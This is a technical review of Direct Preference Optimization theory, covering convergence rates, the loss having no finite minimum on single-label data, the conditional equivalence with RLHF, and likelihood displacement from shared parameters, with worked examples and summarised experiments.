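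### Sampling for quadratic convergence

A sampler can remove this mismatch by drawing pairs with flat slopes more often. The ideal weight for a pair is 1/σ′(t), where t is its reward difference, and this has a convenient form:

1/σ′(t) = 2 + e^t + e^(−t).

Uniform sampling accounts for the constant 2. Each of the other two terms is a product of one factor per response, since e^(r(y)−r(y′)) = e^(r(y)) e^(−r(y′)). The sampler can therefore draw one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r). Mixing these pairs with uniform ones in the right proportion gives exactly the required weights. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, uniform pairs make up between 44% and 50% of the mixture.

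With these weights and a suitable step size, the first-order part of the update replaces every e(y) with the same average, so all the pairwise errors cancel. The second-order remainder is at most 0.49 times the square of the previous largest error, so convergence is quadratic.

The reward-based sampler needs the true rewards. Shi, Zhou and Du also analyse a policy-based version that replaces them with the implicit rewards of the current policy. Their bounds on the largest error are:

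| Exact-gradient steps | Uniform: 0.588ᵀ | Reward-based: 0.5^(2ᵀ−1) | Policy-based: 0.611^(2ᵀ−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |

The reward-based sampler is mainly of theoretical interest, because anyone who knew all the rewards and could list all the responses could compute the optimal policy directly from its closed form. The policy-based sampler needs no separate reward values, but its exact gradient still requires the preference probability for every pair.

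### Noisy gradients and single pairs

With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers guarantee only linear convergence down to a noise floor. Squaring the error is a problem because the expected squared error after a step depends on the fourth power of the error before it, so rare large errors can dominate the average. The policy-based weights also contain e^z and e^(−z), which grow exponentially with the size of the margin, so some pairs must be discarded.

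The noise floor depends on how many comparisons each step uses. If the comparisons are independent, using 100 times as many reduces the noise, and with it the final error, about tenfold.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) analyses updates that use one pair at a time, with its exact preference probability known. The best step size is 1/(β²σ′(λ)), where λ lies between the true reward difference and the current scaled margin. This step moves e(y) and e(y′) to their average, which removes the error for that pair. If the sampler draws both responses uniformly from n possibilities, the expected variance of the e values is multiplied by 1 − 1/n with each draw of a pair.

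For 100 responses, reducing that variance a hundredfold takes about 460 draws. One exact-gradient step uses all 4,950 distinct pairs, so counting steps alone understates the computation exact gradients require. But the ideal step size depends on the unknown reward difference, so a practical method would have to approximate it.

Shi, Zhou and Du also tested their approach on language models, where uniform sampling makes no sense because a random sequence of tokens is almost always gibberish. Their practical sampler skews the model's own distribution by mixing the next-token scores of the policy and the reference. They report an improvement of more than 7.4% over ordinary DPO on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety. The result supports the sampler as a heuristic but doesn't test the convergence rates, because changing the sampler also changes which responses the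 model learns from.

### Finite data and the comparison graph

A real dataset compares only some of the possible pairs. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, proves that gradient descent converges at a linear rate on finite samples. Its policy is closer to a language model's output layer, which scores a candidate by multiplying an embedding of the prompt by a vector for the candidate, called its unembedding. The scores of different responses can therefore depend on one another. The theorem assumes realizable preferences, meaning that the model class can represent the rewards that generated them.

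The rate depends partly on the condition number of the matrix of prompt embeddings, which is large when the embeddings hardly vary along some directions. It also depends on two properties of the comparison graph, in which each response is a node and each compared pair is an edge. The maximum degree is the largest number of comparisons for any one response. The algebraic connectivity measures how well the comparisons connect the graph, and is zero if the graph falls into separate parts.

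The model with one score per response shows why the graph matters. A correction has to spread along its edges, and the response with the most comparisons limits the step size. For ten responses, ignoring differences in the sigmoid's slope and setting the step size from the maximum degree, the slowest component of the error shrinks per step by:

- 56% if the data compare all 45 pairs;
- 9.5% if ten comparisons form a ring;
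- 5.6% if one response meets each of the other nine;
- 2.4% if nine comparisons form a chain.

If the graph is disconnected, the data never determine the reward differences between its parts. If it is connected, how the comparisons are spread can matter as much as how many there are. The last two designs both use nine comparisons, but one converges more than twice as fast as the other.

According to the same paper, the loss converges to its minimum and the learned reward differences converge to the true ones. The paper suggests using the bound to decide which comparisons to collect. But many preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so each prompt's graph has a single edge. Information about other responses must then come from what the model learns from other prompts.

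### Better responses and repeated rounds

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) first analyze a single gradient step. A response's probability rises if its true winning rate against its partners in the data exceeds the rate implied by the current policy. For small steps, the size of the change is proportional to that gap and to how often the response appears. This holds when responses do not influence one another, but shared parameters can reverse the effect.

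To study repeated training, they use a model simple enough to solve exactly. A prompt is a vector x, a response is a number y, and the reward is −(y − w*·x)², so the ideal response is w*·x. The policy draws its responses from a normal distribution with mean w·x and variance v. In every round, DPO finds the exact minimizer, and the new policy becomes the reference for the next round. If the data in each round give some probability to every possible response, then after t rounds

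w_t − w* = β/(β + 2tv₀) × (w₀ − w*) and v_t = βv₀/(β + 2tv₀).

With β = 1 and v₀ = 1, the error falls to 1/3 of its initial size after one round, 1/21 after ten and 1/201 after a hundred. This 1/t rate is slower than linear convergence, even with an exact solution in each round. As the policy's variance falls, the same β keeps the next policy closer to its reference.

The limit also differs from that of the earlier theorems. In this model, t rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/t. Repeated rounds therefore gradually remove the original penalty, and the policy converges to always giving the reward-maximizing response. This is the right outcome only if the reward is correct and the developer wants a single best response.

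Kim and colleagues then examine best-of-K sampling, which draws K responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and pairs it with another independent draw. If the policy's mean is three standard deviations from the ideal response and K is large enough to find a response near it, the average curvature of the loss is about five times that under ordinary sampling. Once the policy is well centred, the curvature is at most three quarters of that under ordinary sampling. These calculations suggest faster early learning but don't prove it, because the accompanying gradient result is only an upper bound. The paper also supports the claim with simulations of the same model.

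The language-model experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and the UltraFeedback dataset. Replacing the chosen responses with the best of several samples from the starting model, as ranked by a reward model, produced a 52.7% win rate over DPO on the original data. A second round, using samples from the improved model, produced win rates of 52.1% over the first round and 58.6% over DPO on the original data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 52.7% and 52.1% rates would imply about 54.8% rather than 58.6%, so the difference must come from noise or from preferences that do not fit that model.

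*What Matters in Data for DPO?* likewise finds that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, while the quality of the rejected ones may have relatively little effect. Both papers link better samples to better policies, but neither result on language models shows that the parameters converge.

### Training across many devices

Jiang extends the analysis to federated training, where preference data stay on separate devices. Each device takes several training steps on its own data before a server averages the resulting models. The theorem assumes that gradient noise is bounded, and so is gradient diversity, which measures how far each device's gradient departs from the average.

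An example with one pair of responses shows the effect of that diversity. Suppose that 90% of users on one device prefer A to B, while users on another are evenly split. The overall preference for A is 70%, so the average loss is lowest at a margin of z = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If each device trains to its own optimum before every averaging step, the two margins are 2.2 and 0, and their average is 1.10. More rounds would not correct this error, which is known as client drift. Averaging more often reduces it but requires more communication.

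Decentralized training has no server, and devices exchange models only with their neighbours. Jiang assumes that the second-largest eigenvalue of the network's averaging matrix is below 1 in absolute value, which ensures that disagreements between devices die out. How quickly they do so depends strongly on the layout of the network. In a ring where every device averages equally with its two neighbours, halving the slowest disagreement takes about 5 exchanges with 10 devices and about 530 with 100. Agreement shows only that the devices have the same policy, and when users' preferences conflict, the policy that minimizes the average loss may suit none of them.

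### The assumptions and real training

No language-model training run satisfies all the conditions behind the fastest rates.

| Assumption | Role in the theorems | Real training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all responses | Shi, Zhou and Du use all pairs in each exact gradient. Kim and colleagues require data with full support, and *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* relies on a connected comparison graph. | Datasets often have one pair per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible responses. |
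| Realizable rewards | The policy class must be able to represent the rewards behind the preferences. Otherwise, minimizing the loss need not recover the target policy. | Preferences can be cyclic or otherwise violate the Bradley–Terry model. A single label treats a pair as unanimous, which no finite reward difference can fit. |
| Separate or linear parameters | Shi, Zhou and Du give each response its own score, while Nika and colleagues use fixed features. Both choices make the loss convex in the parameters. | All the responses share the weights of a deep network, so an update on one pair changes the margins of others. |
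| Exact gradients | Quadratic convergence requires them, as does the linear rate of Nika and colleagues. With noise, the mixed samplers of Shi, Zhou and Du converge linearly to a noise floor. | Developers use small batches, often with one label per pair, and usually clip gradients or rescale them with Adam. |

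## The case that the loss has no finite minimum

The convergence theorems exclude infinite margins by assumption. Shi, Zhou and Du supply the true preference probabilities at every step, and Nika and colleagues confine the weights to a ball. In ordinary DPO training, most datasets record only one label per pair and the parameters are unconstrained, so the loss may have no minimum at any finite margin and approach zero only as the margins grow without bound.

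### Which datasets lack a minimum

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first argued that if raters always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference, and the KL-penalized optimum gives the losing response zero probability at every β.

This can happen even when the true preferences are not certain. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B. If the pair has only one label, the observed preference is always unanimous, and one time in five it favors B. Three independent labels still agree 52% of the time, and ten agree 11% of the time.

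For a policy with one score per response, the loss has no finite minimum exactly when the responses can be divided into two groups, with at least one comparison between them, so that one group wins every comparison against the other. Raising the winning group's scores then always lowers the loss. A single response that never wins is enough to create such a split. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be common in real data, because a small dataset samples many responses only once.

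The loss can have a finite minimum even when each pair of responses is labeled only once. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no group of responses wins all its comparisons with responses outside the group. The loss is lowest when all three margins are zero, so the best policy is the reference itself.

Preference datasets for language models rarely contain such cycles. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the opposite extreme, in which every response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. By their Proposition 1, for any β > 0, every global minimizer makes the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one infinite relative to the reference. No finite parameters achieve this, so "minimizer" here means a limit of policies. Fisch and colleagues consider the setting more realistic than it looks, since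 datasets often have one label per pair while policies have billions of parameters.

### Minima outside the data

The odds can be infinite even when the chosen response is unlikely. According to Fisch and colleagues' Corollary 1, a limiting policy minimizes the loss if and only if the rejected responses have zero total probability and each chosen response has some positive probability. Because that positive probability can be arbitrarily small, nearly all the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

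The loss can even favour such a policy over a sensible one. Take β = 0.1 and a reference that gives probability 0.1 to the chosen response and 0.1 to the rejected one:

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Other responses | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gives the chosen response | 0.9 | 10⁻⁹ | about 0.1 | 20.6 | 0.12 |
| Almost never gives either | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ | almost 1 | 55.3 | 0.004 |

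The second policy has a loss 30 times lower, although it gives the chosen response once in a million samples.

The corollary locates the minima but does not show which one training approaches. In the setting Fisch and colleagues assume, gradient descent from the reference avoids the bad ones. Each update raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount, and does not change the scores of unseen responses. When the margin reaches m, the odds of the chosen response against any unseen response have grown by a factor of e^(m/2).

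The loss therefore allows degenerate minima, but their existence alone does not show that training will fail. Whether training reaches them depends on how the updates move probability. Giving each response a separate score protects against this, but a network loses that protection because its responses share parameters.

### How fast the margins grow

The one-pair model also gives the speed of the growth. When every label favours the chosen response, its differential equation becomes

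dz/dt = 2β² σ(−z) = 2β² / (1 + e^z).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating from z = 0 gives

z + e^z = 1 + 2β²t.

Once z is large, e^z dominates the left-hand side, so z grows approximately like log(2β²t). With β = 0.1, the scaled margin z reaches 5 (m = 50) at t ≈ 7,600 and 10 (m = 100) at t ≈ 1.1 million. Each further unit of z takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

Here t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. In a network, the factor of 2 becomes the squared length of the difference between the two responses' score vectors. This squared length can be much larger than 2 and changes during training, so these values of t do not predict how many steps a language model needs. The slowdown is still logarithmic as long as the length stays roughly constant.

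The same equation shows what β does. The table gives the unscaled margin m, which determines the policy's odds:

| β | m at t = 1,000 | m at t = 10,000 | m at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 79 | 528 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 53 | 99 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 14.5 |

The odds of the chosen response grow without limit in every row, which is why Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can change how fast the policy degenerates but not where it ends up. The effect on speed is large. At t = 10,000, training has raised those odds by a factor of about 20,000 with β = 1 and about 10²³ with β = 0.1.

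A very small β slows the start of training because β multiplies every update. It also allows much larger margins later, so the values in the row for β = 0.01 start lower than those in the row for β = 0.1 and end much higher.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DPO solutions may still reflect the reference in practice, and more so with a stronger penalty, and attributes this to implicit constraints and subtle regularization effects. Limited training time has the same effect in the one-pair model, as the table shows.

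### The direction of the growth

With many pairs and shared parameters, the margins can grow without bound while the direction of the parameter update converges. Soudry and colleagues proved this in 2018 for logistic regression on separable data, meaning data that some weight vector classifies without error. In that setting, the weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin.

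Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this theorem to DPO. They replace the network with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters, known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Each pair then has a fixed feature vector,

Φ = β [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)],

evaluated at the start of training. The scaled margin is the inner product of Φ with the parameter change, so DPO again becomes logistic regression, as it does for log-linear policies. If some parameter change makes every margin positive, the normalized update converges to the maximum-margin direction. Such a change exists whenever the feature vectors are linearly independent, which is plausible when a model has far more parameters than pairs.

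The sigmoid weight on each pair shrinks like e^(−z) as z grows. After long training, the pairs with the smallest margins, called the support pairs, therefore receive almost all the weight, and the update becomes a combination of their feature vectors. Since β multiplies every feature vector equally, it doesn't change the limiting direction.

If two pairs have perpendicular feature vectors, one of length 1 and the other of length 3, the first update moves three times as far along the longer vector as along the shorter one. In the limit the proportions reverse, because reaching the same margin takes three times as much movement along the shorter vector. The change is slow, and at t = 1,000 the ratio is about 2.3 to 1 in favour of the shorter vector, still well short of 3 to 1.

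Long training therefore gives the most influence to pairs that are hard to fit, which can be informative but can also be mislabelled. Sasaki and Sato tracked the total weight that each of 1,000 pairs accumulated. For two small GPT-2 models, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the weight at first and between 40% and 44% after 1,000 epochs. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they saw weight concentrate on a small subset of pairs within three epochs of full fine-tuning.

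These measurements support the predicted concentration, but they do not show that a language model reaches the maximum-margin direction. The theorem describes the limit of infinite training time, while the first-order approximation is reliable only when the parameters are near their starting values, and unbounded growth eventually moves them too far away.

### Contrary labels and short runs

If a dataset includes enough labels favoring each response in a pair, the minimum is finite, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' equivalence with RLHF applies again. Defenders of DPO can reply that raters do disagree, but many datasets don't preserve that disagreement. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) observes that popular preference datasets reflect varied human judgments, while DPO-style methods treat each label as deterministic.

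Disagreement spread across different pairs is less reliable at stopping the margins from growing. If raters prefer a short answer for one prompt and a long answer for a similar prompt, a small model may be unable to fit both labels, and their opposing gradients then stop the margins from growing. A model with linearly independent feature vectors can fit both, along with any mistaken labels. Labels conflict in every model only if they contradict one another about the same responses, as when two raters disagree about one pair or three comparisons form a cycle.

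A second reply is that real runs stop while the margins are still finite. Past a certain point, larger margins hardly reduce the loss, so many finite policies are nearly optimal. Fisch and colleagues point out that a finite reward can come within any chosen distance of the lowest loss. But a finite margin can still be large. Stopping when the loss on a pair reaches 0.01 gives z = 4.6, which for β = 0.1 means m = 46.

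Stopping early also cannot recover every pair's correct margin. In the one-pair model with β = 0.1 and a single label, the time at which training passes the KL-penalized optimum depends on how many raters would really have preferred the chosen response:

| True share preferring the chosen response | Correct scaled margin | Time at which training passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 45 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 219 |
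| 95% | 2.94 | 1,047 |

No single stopping time suits all three pairs. Stopping at t = 219 fits the middle pair but overshoots the close call and undershoots the clear preference. Fisch and colleagues find a related conflict in a simplified language model, where stopping early enough to avoid overfitting pairs of similar responses can leave pairs of dissimilar responses underfitted.

RLHF has the same problem when it fits a reward model, because the reward model uses the same logistic loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be more robust because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty in the second stage can then keep the policy close to the reference policy.

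Stopping training early gives DPO some of the same protection. A DPO policy stopped at a scaled margin of 3 has the same odds for that pair as the exact KL-penalized optimum for a reward difference of 3. RLHF still has one advantage, because developers can check and regularize the reward model before training the policy. Changes to the DPO loss, such as IPO's finite target, address the problem more directly than early stopping does.

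### Whether equivalence depends on the reference

A more recent objection, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, is that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than its rejected partner.

Let δ be the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, without dividing by the reference. If Δr is the difference between their true rewards, the optimum satisfies

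δ(π⋆) = δ(π₀) + Δr/β.

The proposed condition is therefore δ(π₀) > −Δr/β. It fails when the reference favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward to overcome. In the earlier example, 90% of raters prefer the chosen response but the reference favours the rejected one by 100 to 1, so δ(π₀) = −4.6. With β = 1, the optimum still favours the rejected response. With β = 0.1, the optimum has δ = 17.4, and the condition holds.

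Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample to prove that equivalence fails when the condition does not hold. They start from the RLHF optimum π⋆, multiply the chosen response's probability by e^ε and the rejected one's by e^(−ε), and rescale the result to sum to one. This raises the margin by 2ε. The DPO loss on the pair falls from −log σ(Δr) to −log σ(Δr + 2βε), so π⋆ cannot be the DPO optimum.

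The calculation is correct, but it never uses the violated condition because the reference log-odds cancel. The same construction therefore lowers the loss even when the reference strongly favours the chosen response. The proof relies instead on a dataset in which the chosen response is always preferred. For Δr = log 9, β = 1 and ε = 0.5, the construction lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.040 if every label favours the chosen response. If the labels follow the true 90/10 split, it raises the loss from 0.325 to 0.360, and π⋆ remains optimal. Both results hold for any δ(π₀).

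The paper's appendix points to the same explanation. It states that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ(π⋆), and it places the DPO optimum at infinite δ, which is the same unbounded margin that arises with single-label data. In the other half of the proof, which aims to show that the condition is sufficient, π⋆ satisfies the maximum-likelihood condition, which requires labels in Bradley–Terry proportions. The two halves therefore rely on different data, and the sign of δ(π⋆) decides neither case. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' equivalence result depends on whether a finite minimizer exists.

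Yang and colleagues are right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response. They add that the gradient weakens as the policy approaches indifference (δ = 0), so the policy may get stuck. This problem is worse when the reference favours the rejected response more strongly. With β = 0.1 and a reference that favours the rejected response by 100 to 1, the sigmoid weight falls only from 0.5 at the start to 0.39 at indifference. With δ(π₀) = −47, it falls to about 0.009. If every label favours the chosen response, both policies eventually cross indifference in the one-pair model, the first at t ≈ 52 and the second at t ≈ 5,700.

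Deficits of that size do occur. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in a dataset based on UltraFeedback violated their condition. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a mean reward difference of just 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model gives the chosen response a 50.5% chance of being preferred. Differences this small hardly affect the count, so the 45.5% mainly measures how often the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Differences in length may explain part of this, since longer responses usually have lower total probability.

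The same team tested the effect of a bad reference. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the remaining pairs for preference training. Starting from these damaged models, DPO achieved length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Their method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The experiment shows that DPO can recover poorly from a bad reference in a run of ordinary length. It does not test the claimed equivalence condition, because the damaged reference is also the starting model and the competing method pushes the model away from it more strongly.

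DPO can also depart from RLHF when its loss has a finite minimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The data contain fifty comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each of the other two pairs. DPO settles at θ = 0.40, which makes the best response the least likely and reduces the average reward from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons for each pair, it settles at θ = −0.43 and raises the average reward to 1.17. The imbalance matters because this policy cannot make the first response more likely than the third without making the second less likely.

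## The case that shared parameters misdirect the updates

If a policy has a separate score for each response, a DPO step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely, because it raises that response's score, lowers the rejected one's and leaves the rest unchanged. But a language model's responses share parameters, so a change that widens one pair's margin can also raise the scores of responses outside the pair. If those scores rise fast enough, the chosen response becomes less likely even though the loss falls, which is called likelihood displacement.

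### A three-token example

At each position, a language model summarizes the text so far in a vector called the hidden state. A token's score is the inner product of the hidden state and the token's unembedding, or output vector. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden state starts at (0, 0), so all three are equally likely.

The gradient moves the hidden state along the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's, which is (0.1, −0.1). Moving five times that far gives (0.5, −0.5):

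| Token | Output vector | Probability at (0, 0) | Score at (0.5, −0.5) | Probability at (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0) | 33% | 0.5 | 16% |
| Rejected | (0.9, 0.1) | 33% | 0.4 | 14% |
| Third | (2, −2) | 33% | 2.0 | 70% |

The margin has risen from 0 to 0.1, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the third token's output vector points exactly in the direction of the update, and its score has risen four times as much as the chosen token's. A smaller step would also lower the chosen token's probability, which falls from the start of the update. A margin of 1 would require a hidden state of (5, −5), where the chosen token's probability is about three in ten million.

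The example holds the output vectors fixed, but ordinary training changes them too. Their gradient is proportional to the hidden state, which starts at zero in this example, so the gradient also starts at zero. Once the hidden state has moved, updates to the output vectors push the chosen token's probability up, and the outcome depends on whether this effect is stronger than that of the hidden-state updates. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyses the opposite case, where the hidden states are fixed and only the output vectors train. In that case, if the model initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens, the probability of a single-token chosen response rises and that of the rejected response falls.

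### When the two gradients overlap

The same paper gives a rule for any model. Let G⁺ and G⁻ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, and let C be the step size times βσ(−z). For a small step on one pair,

change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C (‖G⁺‖² − G⁺·G⁻),

change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C (G⁺·G⁻ − ‖G⁻‖²).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a margin change of C‖G⁺ − G⁻‖², which is never negative. The probability of the chosen response still falls whenever G⁺·G⁻ exceeds ‖G⁺‖². Each response's change in probability depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

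Suppose that G⁺ has length 1, G⁻ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 1.2, so the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.2C and the rejected one's by −2.8C. In general, the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine is greater than ‖G⁺‖/‖G⁻‖. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely, which is a problem when training is meant to suppress unsafe responses. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which makes a fall in both probabilities more likely.

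Shared text is one source of overlap. A chosen and a rejected response might differ only in one word, "positive" versus "negative", and then continue identically. At the differing word, DPO pushes "positive" up and "negative" down. At every later position, it pushes the same token up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, so the two updates compete. Yuan and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the chosen response loses probability at these positions if the shared words were more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. The total drop in probability is larger when the shared ending is longer.

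Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response's log-probability rose when the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", fell when both had the same short ending, and fell further when the shared ending was longer. But in both cases where it fell, the measured gradients did not satisfy the condition for a fall. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The rule is therefore better at identifying what drives displacement than at predicting the outcome of a particular run.

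### Which pairs cause displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) connects displacement to the geometry of the model's embeddings. Its analysis treats every hidden state and output vector as freely trainable and lets the step size shrink to zero. For single-token responses with output vectors W⁺ (chosen) and W⁻ (rejected), the chosen token's probability is pushed down by the inner product W⁺·W⁻ and by the sum of W·(W⁺ − W⁻) over all other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-token example, these terms start at 0.90 and 0.13. Their total of 1.03 exceeds the 0.94 from the upward terms, which come from the lengths of W⁺ and W⁻.

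The tokens whose output vectors align best with W⁺ − W⁻ gain the most. Output vectors partly encode meaning, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what the two words have in common. The remaining direction can favour words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues looked for this effect with Persona, a dataset of statements to which the model responds with a single token of agreement or disagreement. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on just one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

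| Model | Chosen and rejected tokens | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, in lower case |

The last row has the largest fall, but it is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and they call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as in the other three rows. With one prompt and one-token responses, the falls cannot come from conflicts between training examples or from the length of responses, which earlier explanations blamed.

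For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement but uses hidden states instead of gradients, so computing it takes only one forward pass through the data. The underlying theorem multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets every coefficient to 1 because the measured coefficients were mostly positive.

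Despite this simplification, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

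Part of the score's predictive power may come from response length. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive. If all the hidden states were the same unit vector, a pair with n⁺ chosen and n⁻ rejected tokens would have a score of n⁺(n⁻ − n⁺). A 100-token chosen response with a 150-token rejected one would score 5,000, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500.

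### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same team then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts the pair consisted of two refusals, similar to preferring "No" over "Never".

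On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models had generated the responses in the preference pairs themselves, so unfamiliar training data cannot explain the result.

Razin and colleagues repeated the training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and this time refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Filtering worked about equally well when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when it kept more. Preventing the drop by filtering therefore required discarding at least 85% of the data, which is easier to accept in a narrow task such as refusal than in general preference training.

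### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another route to displacement, which starts from the downward push on the rejected response. Consider one next-token distribution in which every token has its own score. A gradient step of size s that lowers the log-probability of token y changes y's score by −s(1 − p_y) and the score of every other token i by +s·p_i. Likely tokens therefore gain more than unlikely ones. With s = 1, the effect depends strongly on which token the step pushes down:

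| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains about ten, nearly all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this transfer to the most likely token the squeezing effect. If the chosen response depends on B or C, it loses probability too. Pushing down A, by contrast, raises the probability of all the other tokens.

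For a classifier with fixed features, an update that pushes down one token provably always lowers that token's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other token. The remaining tokens tend to become less likely when the distribution is sharply peaked or the pushed token is already unlikely.

This analysis covers only half of a DPO update. The other half, the upward push on the chosen response, adds −s·p_i to the scores of the other tokens. If both pushes act in the same context with the same strength, their p_i terms cancel exactly and leave the harmless update from the start of the section. Squeezing therefore requires the contexts to differ, as they do after the first token on which the two responses disagree. Ren and Sutherland leave open how much of the effect remains, which depends on how similarly the model treats the two contexts.

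Their experiments suggest that much of it survives. They trained Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response. In one experiment, all of these eventually fell over eight epochs of DPO, while the total log-probability of the model's top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63. The model ranks these tokens first at each position while reading the chosen response, so they need not form a sensible text. Developers also usually run only one to three epochs.

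According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the squeezing effect strengthens during training because the rejected response becomes less likely, and the model eventually grows less confident in the chosen response. The sigmoid weight in the DPO gradient should weaken updates late in training, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, argues that the weight often shrinks too little when the rejected response is easy to recognize as bad.

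### When displacement is harmless

Defenders of DPO can reply that a fall in the chosen response's probability is not necessarily a fault. DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that such a fall may often be benign in that setting.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is sometimes correct, because a chosen response only has to be better than the one it was paired with, and both can be poor. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1, 0 and 3. With β = 1, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective lowers the first response's probability from 33% to 11%, although it has a higher reward than the second. But if the data contain no comparisons between the third response and the other two, DPO has no information about the third's quality, so displacement can match the optimum only by chance.

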